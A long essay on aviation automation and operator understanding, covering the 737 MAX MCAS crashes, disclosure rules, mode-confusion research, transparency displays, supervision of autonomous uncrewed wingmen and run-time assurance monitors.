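Boeing's pilots had tried the failure in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the failure, so none of the other warnings from that sensor appeared. According to Insurance Journal (2019), Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had never considered that MCAS might activate repeatedly. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that they also found Boeing had wrongly assumed crews would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds, even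 though the crews didn't know the system existed.

### The two accident flights

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's.

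When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered almost every movement but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing everyone aboard.

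On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor fault. They countered several MCAS inputs before the captain noticed the aircraft trimming itself and used the cut-off switches. When the captain turned the electric trim back on, the problem returned almost at once. The captain cut it off again, and the crew flew on to their destination using manual trim.

This flight is good evidence for Boeing's reasoning, because a crew with no description of MCAS dealt with it using an existing procedure. But the crew went through several activations first, which is evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond immediately. A failure that pauses whenever the pilot trims does not look much like the continuous runaway that Boeing expected them to recognise.

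Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right. After two MCAS inputs, the pilots discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them. That stopped MCAS but left the nose trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the plane level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests someone had switched it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

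In an emergency directive of 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered a change to the 737 MAX flight manual. It described the effects of a faulty sensor, including repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to leave the cut-off switches set for the rest of the flight. Supporters of short manuals favour this sort of entry because it gives pilots the symptoms and the action to take.

Accounts differ on how well the Ethiopian crew had learned how to disable MCAS. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the pilots "supposedly knew about MCAS" and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the official investigation found that the crew could not have recovered without an applicable procedure or appropriate training.

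### The manual or the machine

Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) a year after the Lion Air crash. The report named nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). One was the absence of MCAS from the manuals and training, which "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems" (quoted in The Independent). The investigators also criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the use of a single sensor and the airline's maintenance. They recommended that the FAA review its guidance on what manuals should contain (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

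The NTSB focused on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered the effect of several simultaneous alerts. None of the three crews had reacted as Boeing assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers assess each failure together with all the alerts that might accompany it, and that aircraft help pilots identify the most urgent action.

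Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that Boeing maintained pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow the established procedure. But Boeing also redesigned MCAS. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, the new version needs input from both sensors before it activates, and its authority is limited so that pilots can override it with their controls. Boeing said these changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from recurring, and that it was also updating the manuals and training.

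There is a strong argument that the design and the assumptions were at least as much to blame as the omission. One bad sensor should not have been able to make the system push the nose down repeatedly, and the Ethiopian crew apparently identified the right switches but still crashed. A manual entry would have left that hazard in place and relied on pilots to control it while a stick shaker and several alerts distracted them.

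The Lion Air first officer's search for a checklist also supports the case for brevity, but only weakly. Finding the right one took four minutes, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*, and more material would hardly have made the search quicker. But the first officer had a record of difficulties in training and had not mastered the steps that pilots are supposed to memorise, so the handbook's length may not explain the delay.

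Even so, the Lion Air crew could have used one of the omitted facts, that MCAS did not operate with the flaps extended. The captain had the flaps extended again after MCAS first activated, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight could have landed safely if they had stayed out. The crew had no way of knowing that retracting them would allow MCAS to activate again. One sentence about the flaps would have told them, so leaving it out fails the test that supporters of short manuals propose.

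Barshi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by formal modelling. The 737 has a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the electric trim motor when a pilot moves the control column against the trim. Pulling back therefore stops a faulty autopilot from trimming the nose down, but it doesn't stop MCAS. Boeing had the switch disabled whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to be able to work against a pilot who was pulling back.

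A pilot who hasn't heard of MCAS knows of only one state, "the aircraft is trimming itself nose-down", where the machine has two, and the same pull on the column has different results in each. The three-speed manual for the transmission has the same fault, since one push of the lever could lead to medium or high. Heymann and Degani's method would keep the two states separate if somebody had listed stopping unwanted trim as one of the pilot's tasks. Barshi and colleagues built their model after the accidents, when everyone knew which task to include. They suggest closing such a gap with a clear mode indication, an alert or training.

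The 737 MAX therefore counts more against Boeing's judgement of what was relevant than against the principle of leaving out irrelevant logic. But the principle depends on someone judging relevance, usually designers who already expect the system to work and the crew to respond correctly.

### Disclosure rules since 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, limits manufacturers' discretion over what to tell operators. Makers of large civil aircraft must give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that, without a crew command, operates a function critical to controlling the aircraft or changes its flight path or speed. The FAA must ensure that the manuals describe how such a system works and what the crew should do if it fails or behaves abnormally.

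MCAS fits that description. Under the Act, a manufacturer can't omit such a system on the grounds that pilots will rarely encounter it or will respond correctly without knowing what it is. The law doesn't require manuals to describe every branch, since a description of how a system operates can leave out much of its internal logic. Manual writers still have to judge which details matter, such as the position of the flaps.

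As of August 2026, Section 25.1302 had not changed since the FAA adopted it in 2013, and the rule itself did not define "operationally-relevant". The rule also applies only to equipment that pilots use from a seat on the flight deck, so it would not cover the ground station from which a pilot directs an RQ-4D.

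## The case for changing the machine: simpler logic and displays of what comes next

Automation that is hard to explain is hard to document well in a manual. In *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, Vakil and Hansman (2000), then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that airliner automation was close to becoming too complex for pilots to supervise, and that manufacturers should change how they design it. They wanted simpler logic, and they built a display that showed pilots which mode would come next. Either change would leave operators with less to memorise.

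### How the logic became hard to explain

An airliner's autoflight system combines its autopilot, automatic throttles and flight management computer. Each of its modes steers the aircraft towards a target, such as an altitude, a speed or a rate of climb. When engineers needed a behaviour that no existing mode could produce, they added a mode and usually kept the old ones. The Boeing 727's autopilot, from 1964, could hold an altitude or follow a radio glide slope towards the runway, but could not control the throttles. By 1983 the Boeing 757 could fly a whole programmed vertical path, change modes by itself along the way, and intervene if the aircraft flew too fast or neared a stall.

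Vakil and Hansman looked for a consistent overall model of how such systems behave in nine types of airliner and found none. The avionics manufacturers they contacted could not supply one either. The documents submitted to the FAA specified the software in detail but contained no overall model. Pilots therefore build their own mental models from training and ordinary flights, and these models may fail in a mode the pilots seldom use.

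MIT researchers searched voluntary incident reports from 1990 to 1994 and found 184 about crews and automation. Nearly 63 per cent concerned the aircraft's vertical path or speed, where the modes are most complicated. The true share may be lower, because air traffic control radar measures altitude more precisely than position, and crews may be more willing to report errors that controllers can see.

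### A two-second timer

The Boeing 737's altitude knob shows how strange the result can be. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 4,000 feet per minute towards a selected altitude of 29,000 feet. As it passes 31,000 feet, the pilot turns the knob to 35,000. What happens next depends on how fast the pilot turns it:

- If the pilot turns it quickly, the aircraft keeps descending, away from the altitude the pilot has just selected. The autopilot will not level it off before it reaches the ground.
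- If the pilot turns it very slowly, the aircraft levels off near 31,000 feet.
- At about one click per second, the aircraft begins to level off and then returns to a descent, but a shallower one.

The cause is a timer that makes the autopilot wait two seconds after each change in the selected altitude before acting on it, probably so that the aircraft doesn't respond to every number the knob passes through. Each click restarts the timer. During a quick turn, the selected altitude passes the aircraft's own altitude while the timer is still running, so the autopilot never starts to level off. During a very slow turn, the timer runs out between clicks, and the autopilot captures whatever altitude the knob has reached. At the middle speed, the autopilot has just begun to level off when the next click returns it to its descent mode, with the reduced rate of descent at that moment as its new target.

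Vakil and Hansman had to work this out in simulators because the training material didn't mention the timer. They tried the same manoeuvre in other aircraft. When the pilot turned the knob at the middle speed, the Boeing 757 and 777 descended a few hundred feet more while levelling off. The Airbus A320 kept descending however fast the pilot turned the knob.

A similar timer contributed to injuries on an MD-11 near Westerly, Rhode Island, in July 1996. The autopilot was levelling the aircraft after a descent when the first officer adjusted the vertical speed wheel seven times. Each adjustment stopped the levelling-off for two seconds, and the aircraft descended through its assigned altitude. The captain pulled up steeply by hand, which seriously injured one passenger and slightly injured another passenger and two flight attendants. The airline's operations and training staff had not known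 about the delay, and the aircraft manufacturer's operating and training material did not cover it. The avionics maker's pilot guide described it, but as a way to leave the levelling mode.

Defenders of complete manuals could fairly answer that one sentence telling crews to leave the wheel alone during level-off would probably have prevented those injuries. The problem with the 737's knob is harder to solve with a written instruction. A manual could explain the three outcomes, but the cockpit doesn't show whether the timer is running, and a pilot busy with a new clearance is unlikely to count the seconds between clicks. A knob that works the same way at any speed would be better.

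### Writing the explanation before the software

Manufacturers usually specify and build the software first and then describe it for pilots. Any oddity that survives testing becomes another paragraph in the manual. Vakil and Hansman proposed the reverse order, which they called the Operator Directed Process:

1. Designers work out what the automation has to do, including how it will fit airline procedures and air traffic control.
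2. With pilots' help, they write an "automation model", a short account of the system that a pilot can use in flight. It has to explain every behaviour that a pilot must understand to operate the aircraft, including in emergencies.
3. They draft the training material and procedures from this model, and pilots and instructors comment on them.
4. Engineers derive the software specification from the training material, adding the technical detail that pilots don't need.
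5. Regulators compare the finished system with the automation model and the training material, as well as with its specification.

The designers repeat these steps with prototypes. If engineers cannot build what the training material describes, they must change the pilots' model, check that the new version still makes sense to pilots, and then rewrite the specification, rather than just add an exception to the manual.

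Under this process, somebody on the 737 project would have had to write a lesson on how fast to turn the altitude knob. An instructor would probably have objected while the design was still cheap to change. Engineers can still build complicated behaviour, but they have to be able to explain it first. Vakil and Hansman accept that designers may have to limit a function if it is too complicated to explain in a way pilots can use.

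The evidence that this works is thin. Vakil and Hansman's only trial of the process produced an electronic billing card for doctors. The doctors needed little training and liked the card, but the trial did not compare it with one designed in the usual way. The developers also left the documentation until the final stages, and concluded that the automation model had mattered most and the training material less than expected. The trial therefore gives some support for agreeing on a simple account of a machine before building it, but very little for writing the training material first.

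A preliminary experiment supports the more basic claim that consistent machines are easier to predict. Vakil and Hansman asked people to predict how two kinds of pocket calculator would behave. One was an ordinary four-function calculator. The other used reverse Polish notation, in which the user enters the numbers before the operation, and its rules were more consistent. People predicted its behaviour more accurately. An autopilot has many more modes than a calculator, and its user has less time to think, so the experiment cannot show how much consistency would help in a cockpit.

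### Which branches to simplify

Designers can decide where to start simplifying an existing system by using cyclomatic complexity, a measure from computer science that counts the independent paths through a program. Vakil and Hansman applied it to the conditions that move an autopilot from one mode to another. A change that depends on a single switch scores 2, while the change from a 757-style "flight level change" climb to holding an altitude scores 5.

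In a survey that drew 93 responses, pilots named the mode changes they found most complicated. The 29 changes the researchers analysed scored higher on the measure, on average, than a sample of typical mode changes from the 737 and 757. However, the scores did not predict which of these difficult changes pilots would rate as more complicated than others. The researchers suspected this was because they had calculated the scores from the operating manuals, whereas the pilots were judging their own understanding of the system. Designers can use the measure to find parts of the logic that deserve attention, but not to determine how much complexity a pilot can handle.

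Designers can also compare the mode changes the software allows with those crews use. Many permitted changes never occurred during observed 757 passenger flights. Some of these may be unnecessary, and removing them would shorten both the software and the manual. Others are needed only in rare events. Pilots seldom go around from a final approach, for example, but no designer would remove that option, so crews need extra training in it.

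### Finding confusing modes before the aircraft flies

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety at MIT, led a group that searched specifications for six features it had identified as likely to confuse operators: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, mode changes that the operator didn't command, missing feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, describes the group's search for these features in a flight management system loosely based on the MD-11's, with many details made up. The researchers modelled what pilots are told about the system, the steps pilots take to use it, and what the software does.

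In one scenario, the aircraft is descending along a programmed path and picking up too much speed. If it exceeds the speed limit 750 feet above the altitude where that limit applies, the software stops the descent and levels the aircraft. The software resumes the descent once the speed is three knots below the limit. The pilot commands neither change. A message about the speed limit appears and later disappears, but the display of the current mode stays the same. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested announcing "stop descent" and "begin descent", which would keep the branch but tell the pilot that the aircraft had taken it.

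They also found two similar messages that call for different responses. "Add drag" appears when the aircraft is more than five knots too fast, and the pilot must then use the speed brakes. "Reduce drag" appears when it is more than five knots too slow, but the pilot does not have to act, because the software adds thrust if the speed falls to ten knots below the target. A pilot who has learned that one message is an instruction could reasonably assume the other is too. The group also compared the pilots' guide with the software specification and found that they gave different conditions for starting the descent.

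A person has to draw up these models and search them. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) had a computer do the search. Like Heymann and Degani, Rushby ran a model of the machine alongside a model of what the user believes. The computer then tried every possible order of events until the two models conflicted.

Rushby's example came from a NASA simulator study of the MD-88 airliner. A crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain had armed "altitude capture", which makes the aircraft stop climbing at the selected altitude. Near that altitude, the autopilot began to level off and therefore disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of its levelling mode. With capture now disarmed, nothing would stop the climb. As the aircraft passed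 5,000 feet the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm", although capture had armed correctly before his adjustment cancelled its effect. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby assumed that a pilot would expect capture, once armed, to last until the aircraft reached the selected altitude. Three events are enough to prove that expectation wrong.

| Event | State of the autopilot | Will the climb stop? | What the pilot expects |
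|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms altitude capture | Climbing, capture armed | Yes | It will stop |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Levelling off, capture disarmed | Yes | It will stop |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | Climbing, capture disarmed | No | It will stop |

Test pilots might fly for months without making the third input at the critical moment. A program like the one Rushby used can search tens of millions of states, so it will find such a sequence of inputs if the model contains it. The designers can then change the logic, add a warning or revise the training.

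Rushby had to guess what pilots believe, and their beliefs may differ. Rushby considers a plausible guess good enough, because the aim is to find suspicious designs, not to prove a design safe. The model also leaves out quantities such as exact speeds and altitudes, since including them could produce too many states to search.

That omission matters when a branch depends on speed. In 1994, Tarom flight 381, an Airbus A310 approaching Orly, near Paris, suddenly pitched up after its crew extended the flaps at too high a speed. The autopilot had detected the excess speed and switched to a mode that flew towards the selected altitude. The crew, following normal procedure, had already selected the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing, so the aircraft climbed. According to Vakil and Hansman, the engineers had followed the rule that the aircraft always flies towards the selected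 altitude, but pilots expected a descending aircraft to keep descending. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* analyses the same incident, combines model checking with a simulation, and explains why model checking alone has difficulty with such a system.

Airbus first issued a bulletin warning pilots to respect the flap speed limits, which left it to every crew to avoid triggering the branch. It has since replaced the speed-protection logic, removing the branch.

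### Whether simpler logic costs capability

Engineers have reasons for many of the exceptions that make autopilots hard to learn. On several Boeing aircraft, the altitude-hold button works in most modes but has no effect once the aircraft is following the glide slope to the runway. A pilot who presses it then may think the autopilot has failed. But the exception also prevents an accidental touch from interrupting a landing, so removing it would simplify the logic at the expense of safety during the approach.

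Airbus faced a similar choice with the A320. In early A320s, if the pilot selected an altitude above the aircraft during a descent, the autopilot changed modes and climbed towards it. That was easy to understand, but an accidental turn of the knob could cause a large change in pitch and power. Airbus changed the software so that the aircraft keeps descending at its current rate. The ride is smoother, but the aircraft now flies away from the altitude the pilot selected.

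Supporters of simplification can reply that a machine may be complicated inside and still behave simply. The Boeing 747 had a separate mode for holding altitude in turbulence. The 757 did without it, probably because its improved altitude-hold mode could do both jobs, so pilots had one mode fewer to learn and lost nothing. A more ambitious case is the 787's response to the failure of both engines, which leaves the pilot little to remember. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Mike Carriker, a Boeing chief pilot, said that the pilot selects two autopilot modes, one for the descent and one for the heading, and can then "sit there". The autopilot keeps working on electricity from a small turbine in the airstream, and the engines automatically attempt to restart.

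This is a good answer as long as the hidden machinery works. Boeing also meant MCAS to make a new aircraft feel familiar, but the simplicity disappeared when a sensor failed. Designers should judge an interface's simplicity by what the operator has to sort out when something fails, as well as by how it works on a normal flight.

The steady increase in connections between systems has also worked against simplification. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the Brittleness Problem*, describes alerting systems that automatically bring up the relevant checklist and digital checklists that detect how the crew has configured the aircraft. A flight management computer can receive a flight plan over a wireless link and use it to calculate the aircraft's performance. These functions save crews work, but they also create more ways for an error in one system to affect another.

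### Displays of the next branch

If engineers can't or won't remove a branch, they can still show the operator when the aircraft is about to take it. Even a small change to a display can help. On early A320s, pilots used the same control to set a descent as either a rate or an angle. On the display, a rate of 3,300 feet per minute and an angle of 3.3 degrees differed only by a decimal point and a label. Investigators suspected that confusion between the two contributed to a crash near Strasbourg in 1992. Later A320s show the rate with four digits and the angle with two. Pilots still have to choose the right mode, but they no longer have to look for a decimal point to tell which one is active.

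Operators need more information from the display when an agent chooses its own actions. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), defined transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model divides this information into three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, Level 2 covers its reasons, and Level 3 covers what the operator should expect to happen.

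Suppose an uncrewed aircraft breaks off its approach. At Level 1 its display might read, "Going around, climbing to 3,000 feet". Level 2 would add "Fuel imbalance above limit". Level 3 might add "Next approach in 12 minutes, fuel for one more attempt". An operator who sees all three can tell what the aircraft will do next without having memorised the go-around logic. The U.S. Air Force's 2015 study of autonomy similarly recommended that people and machines exchange the current status of a situation, their understanding of it and their projections of it.

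Vakil and Hansman tested a display of this kind on airline pilots. It showed the aircraft's vertical path from the side, as a moving map shows its route from above. The current mode appeared over the aircraft symbol, and the next mode and its new targets appeared over the point where that mode was predicted to engage. Pilots watched simulated flights while a researcher operated the controls. They pressed a button and explained their concern whenever they thought that the aircraft had changed mode without a command or that somebody had made an error.

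With the display, pilots recognised sooner that the aircraft would miss an altitude restriction, and some could tell air traffic control how far past the waypoint it would reach the required altitude. Their understanding of mode problems also improved across the whole set of flights, although this result was reported at the 90 per cent significance level, which is less strict than the usual 95. The display helped less when another instrument already showed the same information. Most pilots liked it, but they were volunteers and may already have been fond of new technology.

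Army researchers have run simulation experiments closer to the work of an uncrewed vehicle's operator. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* summarises two projects, one on a robot that accompanies an infantry squad and the other on an agent that helps an operator manage several uncrewed vehicles. Across the studies, operators performed better with more transparent agents and considered them more trustworthy.

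The improvement in performance is more encouraging than the increase in trust, because trust is useful only if the agent deserves it. A clear display could make a bad recommendation more persuasive. To find out whether operators trust an agent appropriately, experimenters have to include cases in which the agent is wrong and count how often operators reject its advice.

### When the link fails

A pilot in a cockpit can still see the display when the automation misbehaves. An RQ-4D pilot, however, receives the aircraft's status over the same kind of link whose failure triggers the lost-link branch, so the display stops updating when the pilot most needs it.

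The ground station could continue to show a prediction calculated from its own copy of the mission plan. This would be useful for a fixed route to a holding area. It would be less reliable if the aircraft encountered a fault or a strong wind that the ground station didn't know about, and less reliable still if an onboard planner could choose a new route.

A better answer is to show the lost-link branch before it begins. While the link is working, the display could show what the aircraft would do if the link failed at that moment. For Cantwell's aircraft, which would hold for three hours with fuel for two, it might read, "Hold for 3 hours. Fuel runs out after 2." The pilot could then shorten the hold before the link failed, without having to remember that the aircraft's software doesn't check the fuel. However, the display's software would have to compare the hold time with the fuel remaining,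 so its designers would need to have anticipated a problem that the aircraft's designers missed.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

With rule-based automation, a display can report the condition that triggered a branch, but that report may still mislead the operator. An MCAS display that read "High angle of attack" would have correctly described the software's input on the Lion Air flight, but the aircraft's angle of attack was not high. Telling the crew that the two sensors disagreed would have been more useful.

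A learned policy may have no written condition to report. Engineers can build another program to explain its actions, but an explanation that sounds sensible might have little to do with the calculation that led to the action. An operator who believes it could expect the wrong behaviour the next time conditions change.

One advantage of predictions is that an operator can check them. If a display shows that the aircraft will turn north in two minutes, the operator will soon see whether it does. But the display may calculate its prediction differently from the way the aircraft's software chooses the action. Vakil and Hansman's display drew the aircraft's future path by extending its current state in a straight line. A display that did this without accounting for the 737's two-second timer could be wrong about exactly the kind of descent that confuses pilots. It is safest to take the prediction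 from the software that will choose the action, provided that software plans far enough ahead.

### How much an operator can take in

Every line on a display takes time to read, and pilots who control several aircraft will have little time to spare. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a training and simulation conference on 1 December 2026 that the mental workload was already overwhelming operators (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He warned that the service risks "drowning people in the data" once it connects its aircraft and sensors.

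Cropsey was speaking partly about Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed wingmen that the Air Force wants to fly with its fighters. The Air Force has ordered two designs into production and expects F-22 pilots to be the first to control them from the air. It has not made clear how many each pilot will manage, but past proposals range from three to eight. If eight aircraft each displayed one item at each of Chen and colleagues' three levels, the pilot would have 24 items to follow while flying a fighter.

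Cropsey gave no measurements, but the U.S. Air Force's 2015 study lends the warning some support. The study draws on about four decades of research and experience, and it lists slower decisions among the known problems of automation. People take longer to decide when they use decision aids, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. Using fewer screens doesn't solve the problem either. The number of cockpit displays fell after the early 1970s, largely because engineers put several pages on each screen, and pilots may have to work harder to find the page they need.

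Cropsey proposes making the interface simple, however complicated the system behind it becomes. He compares it to a phone, which people can use without knowing anything about its electronics. He also wants the Air Force to test its designs in simulation, where mistakes do little harm. Trevithick notes that the Marine Corps and the Navy face the same questions with their own wingmen.

A display can save the pilot's attention by showing less when nothing unusual is happening. Vakil and Hansman suggested drawing pilots' attention to rare modes and unexpected changes, which they have had the least practice in recognising. A wingman's display could normally show only its current task, and add the reason and the next branch when the aircraft changes its plan or is about to reach a limit. The designers would have to decide which changes deserve the pilot's attention. Boeing made a similar decision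 when it left MCAS out of the manual, and a display that fails to show an important change would leave a pilot just as uninformed.

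## The case for judging unexpected behaviour against limits and probabilities

In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) would rather train operators to expect surprises from an agent and to decide whether each one is sound or faulty than try to make surprises rarer. People who want fuller manuals, shorter manuals or better displays all hope to make them rarer. Major Greg Search is a test pilot who operated the YFQ-42A, one of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, before anyone else in the Air Force had operated one. He argues that the Air Force might as well buy more remote-controlled drones if operators stop an agent whenever it does something unexpected, because the reason to pay for an agent is that it can find solutions its operator would not have thought of.

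Suspicion of unexpected behaviour makes sense with rule-based automation. If the aircraft turns left unexpectedly, either the software has a fault or the operator didn't know about a branch. With an agent, the turn may also be correct even though nobody foresaw it. Search has reviewed the three volumes of flying manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted for Collaborative Combat Aircraft. He writes that operators still have no guidance for telling whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

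### The first live flight

In autumn 2025, Search stood by to take control during the first live flight of the agent software on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed and choose turns that kept it inside a mapped area, which would have been easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot. The aircraft made a turn that Search considered inappropriate, so he commanded it to fly a heading the team had planned beforehand. He wanted to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn, which might have caused a mid-air collision.

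The flight shows that a simple task can call for judgement, but it is weak evidence that operators can tell good surprises from bad ones. Search stopped the behaviour and put the aircraft on a course that people had already chosen, as a cautious pilot would with any automation. He doesn't say whether the turn would have taken the aircraft out of the area or was merely odd. He also had an expert on call and nothing more urgent to do. He points out that combat will not offer such controlled conditions and that there won't be enough experts.

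### A patrol area with a missing corner

Search also describes a routine combat patrol in which one corner of the assigned area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route without much thought, but an agent now has many more routes to choose from. It may cut the corner to cover more ground instead of following the boundary.

Whether that is sound depends on where the shortcut goes. If it stays inside the remaining area, it may be a better patrol than the crew would have drawn. If it crosses the closed corner, the aircraft has broken a limit and may meet whatever caused the closure. An operator can check on a map whether the route crosses that corner. Judging whether it still covers the most important part of the area is harder, especially if nobody told the agent which part that was.

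Search expects such a case to lead, under current guidance, to a change at Air Force level, an amendment to the aircraft's manual, or no fix at all. He proposes an "agent manual" on supervising agents that would cover every aircraft using the same control software. Collaborative Combat Aircraft share an autonomy core that is separate from the vehicle's hardware, so a unit that diagnosed the corner-cutting could pass its findings to the other fleets without waiting for each to amend its own manual. The Air Force already has manuals for missions that involve many kinds of aircraft, such as flight testing and evacuating patients.

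Search rejects having senior leaders tell units how to use agents in combat, because he thinks the people who fight should decide what is valuable. He considers advice in aircraft manuals to expect the unexpected too vague to be worth printing. He also rejects amending Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, because limits on individual subsystems would be too detailed for it. His objection to vagueness applies to his own proposal too, since a manual that only told operators to judge surprises on their merits would help nobody. The manual's usefulness therefore depends on the categories and numbers in it.

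### Difficulty, probability and attention

The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent. A pilot who has spent 20 years supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to switch to stealth missions in a B-2. An agent trained to support troops in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of another shape. Search would therefore sort the work into tasks that recur across missions, such as avoiding an airspace boundary or timing a weapon's release. Operators would compare the inputs they expect that day with those in the agent's training. Combat aircrews would make the final decision on the categories.

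For each task, simulators would produce what Search calls a heatmap of the agent's reliability under different conditions. He wants the manual to state the results as probabilities, because human intuition about what is difficult may be wrong for an agent. Operators would also have to consider whether the sensor data used in training matched the quality of the data they expect on the mission.

The operator's spare attention would count as another input. Search says he can fly only one drone at a time if he is landing it with a joystick, but potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to send a command only once every five minutes. At 400 knots, an uncrewed wingman covers about 62 kilometres in that time. The manual would therefore rate a task as harder when it needs commands more often than the operator can give them.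 A pilot that busy can't judge every surprise as it happens, and has to do most of the judging earlier, when deciding which tasks to give the agent.

### From a reliability figure to a decision

To see how an operator might use these probabilities, suppose engineers simulate 1,000 patrols in each of two areas while experienced operators watch. Each patrol has at most one unexpected turn, and every faulty turn is unexpected.

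| Area | Unexpected turns | Faulty turns | Patrols without a fault | Chance that an unexpected turn is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 100 | 5 | 99.5% | 5% |
| Rectangle with a corner missing | 200 | 60 | 94% | 30% |

A heatmap that gave only the share of patrols without a fault would mislead an operator who had just seen an odd turn. Most of the successful patrols contained no odd turns, so they are weak evidence about this one. The operator needs the last column, and engineers can fill it in only if they record behaviour that surprises people as well as faults.

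The right response also depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the turn is faulty, H the harm if the operator lets a faulty turn continue, and C the cost of interrupting a sound one. If an intervention always prevents the harm, the operator should intervene when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

In this example, C is 1, and H is 10 in empty airspace or 100 near other aircraft. In the rectangle, the expected harm in empty airspace is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, less than the expected loss from interrupting, 0.95, so the operator should leave the agent alone. Near other aircraft, the expected harm rises to 5, so the operator should step in. With a corner missing, the operator should step in even in empty airspace, because the expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the expected loss from interrupting is only 0.7.

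Pilots won't do this calculation in combat, so the manual's writers would have to do it beforehand and print the resulting rules. In a rectangle, the pilot would correct an unexpected turn only when other aircraft are near. In a rectangle with a corner missing, the pilot would always correct it. These rules reintroduce a small decision tree, but it covers the operator's response instead of the aircraft's logic.

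### Run-time assurance

Even a well-informed operator will sometimes let a faulty action continue, or be too busy to notice it. Run-time assurance can limit the damage. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a common arrangement with four parts:

- The primary controller flies the mission. It can be a human pilot, conventional software or a neural network.
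- A monitor watches the aircraft's state and checks whether it is about to break a limit.
- A switching condition determines when the primary controller loses control.
- A backup controller then carries out a fallback, such as a climb or a turn.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works this way. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another jet, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

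The primary controller there was a person, but the monitor would have worked the same way with an agent, because it needs no information about how the controller chose its commands. Engineers can therefore verify the monitor and the fallback without analysing the agent, and need not repeat the verification each time the agent changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same basic design for systems that include large AI models, with a verified safe controller ready to replace the learned one.

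The fallback has to begin while it can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet crashed, but no driver could prevent it. The monitor must therefore check whether the fallback would still keep the aircraft within its limits if it began now.

### Turning before a boundary

The US Air Force Test Pilot School helped to test this idea in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. A system called Guardrails supervised a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used a level 180-degree turn as the fallback. The radius of a level turn is

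R = V² / (g × tan φ),

where V is the airspeed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. For an RQ-4D at 350 knots and 20 degrees of bank, this gives about 5.6 miles, which fits Cantwell's figure of more than five.

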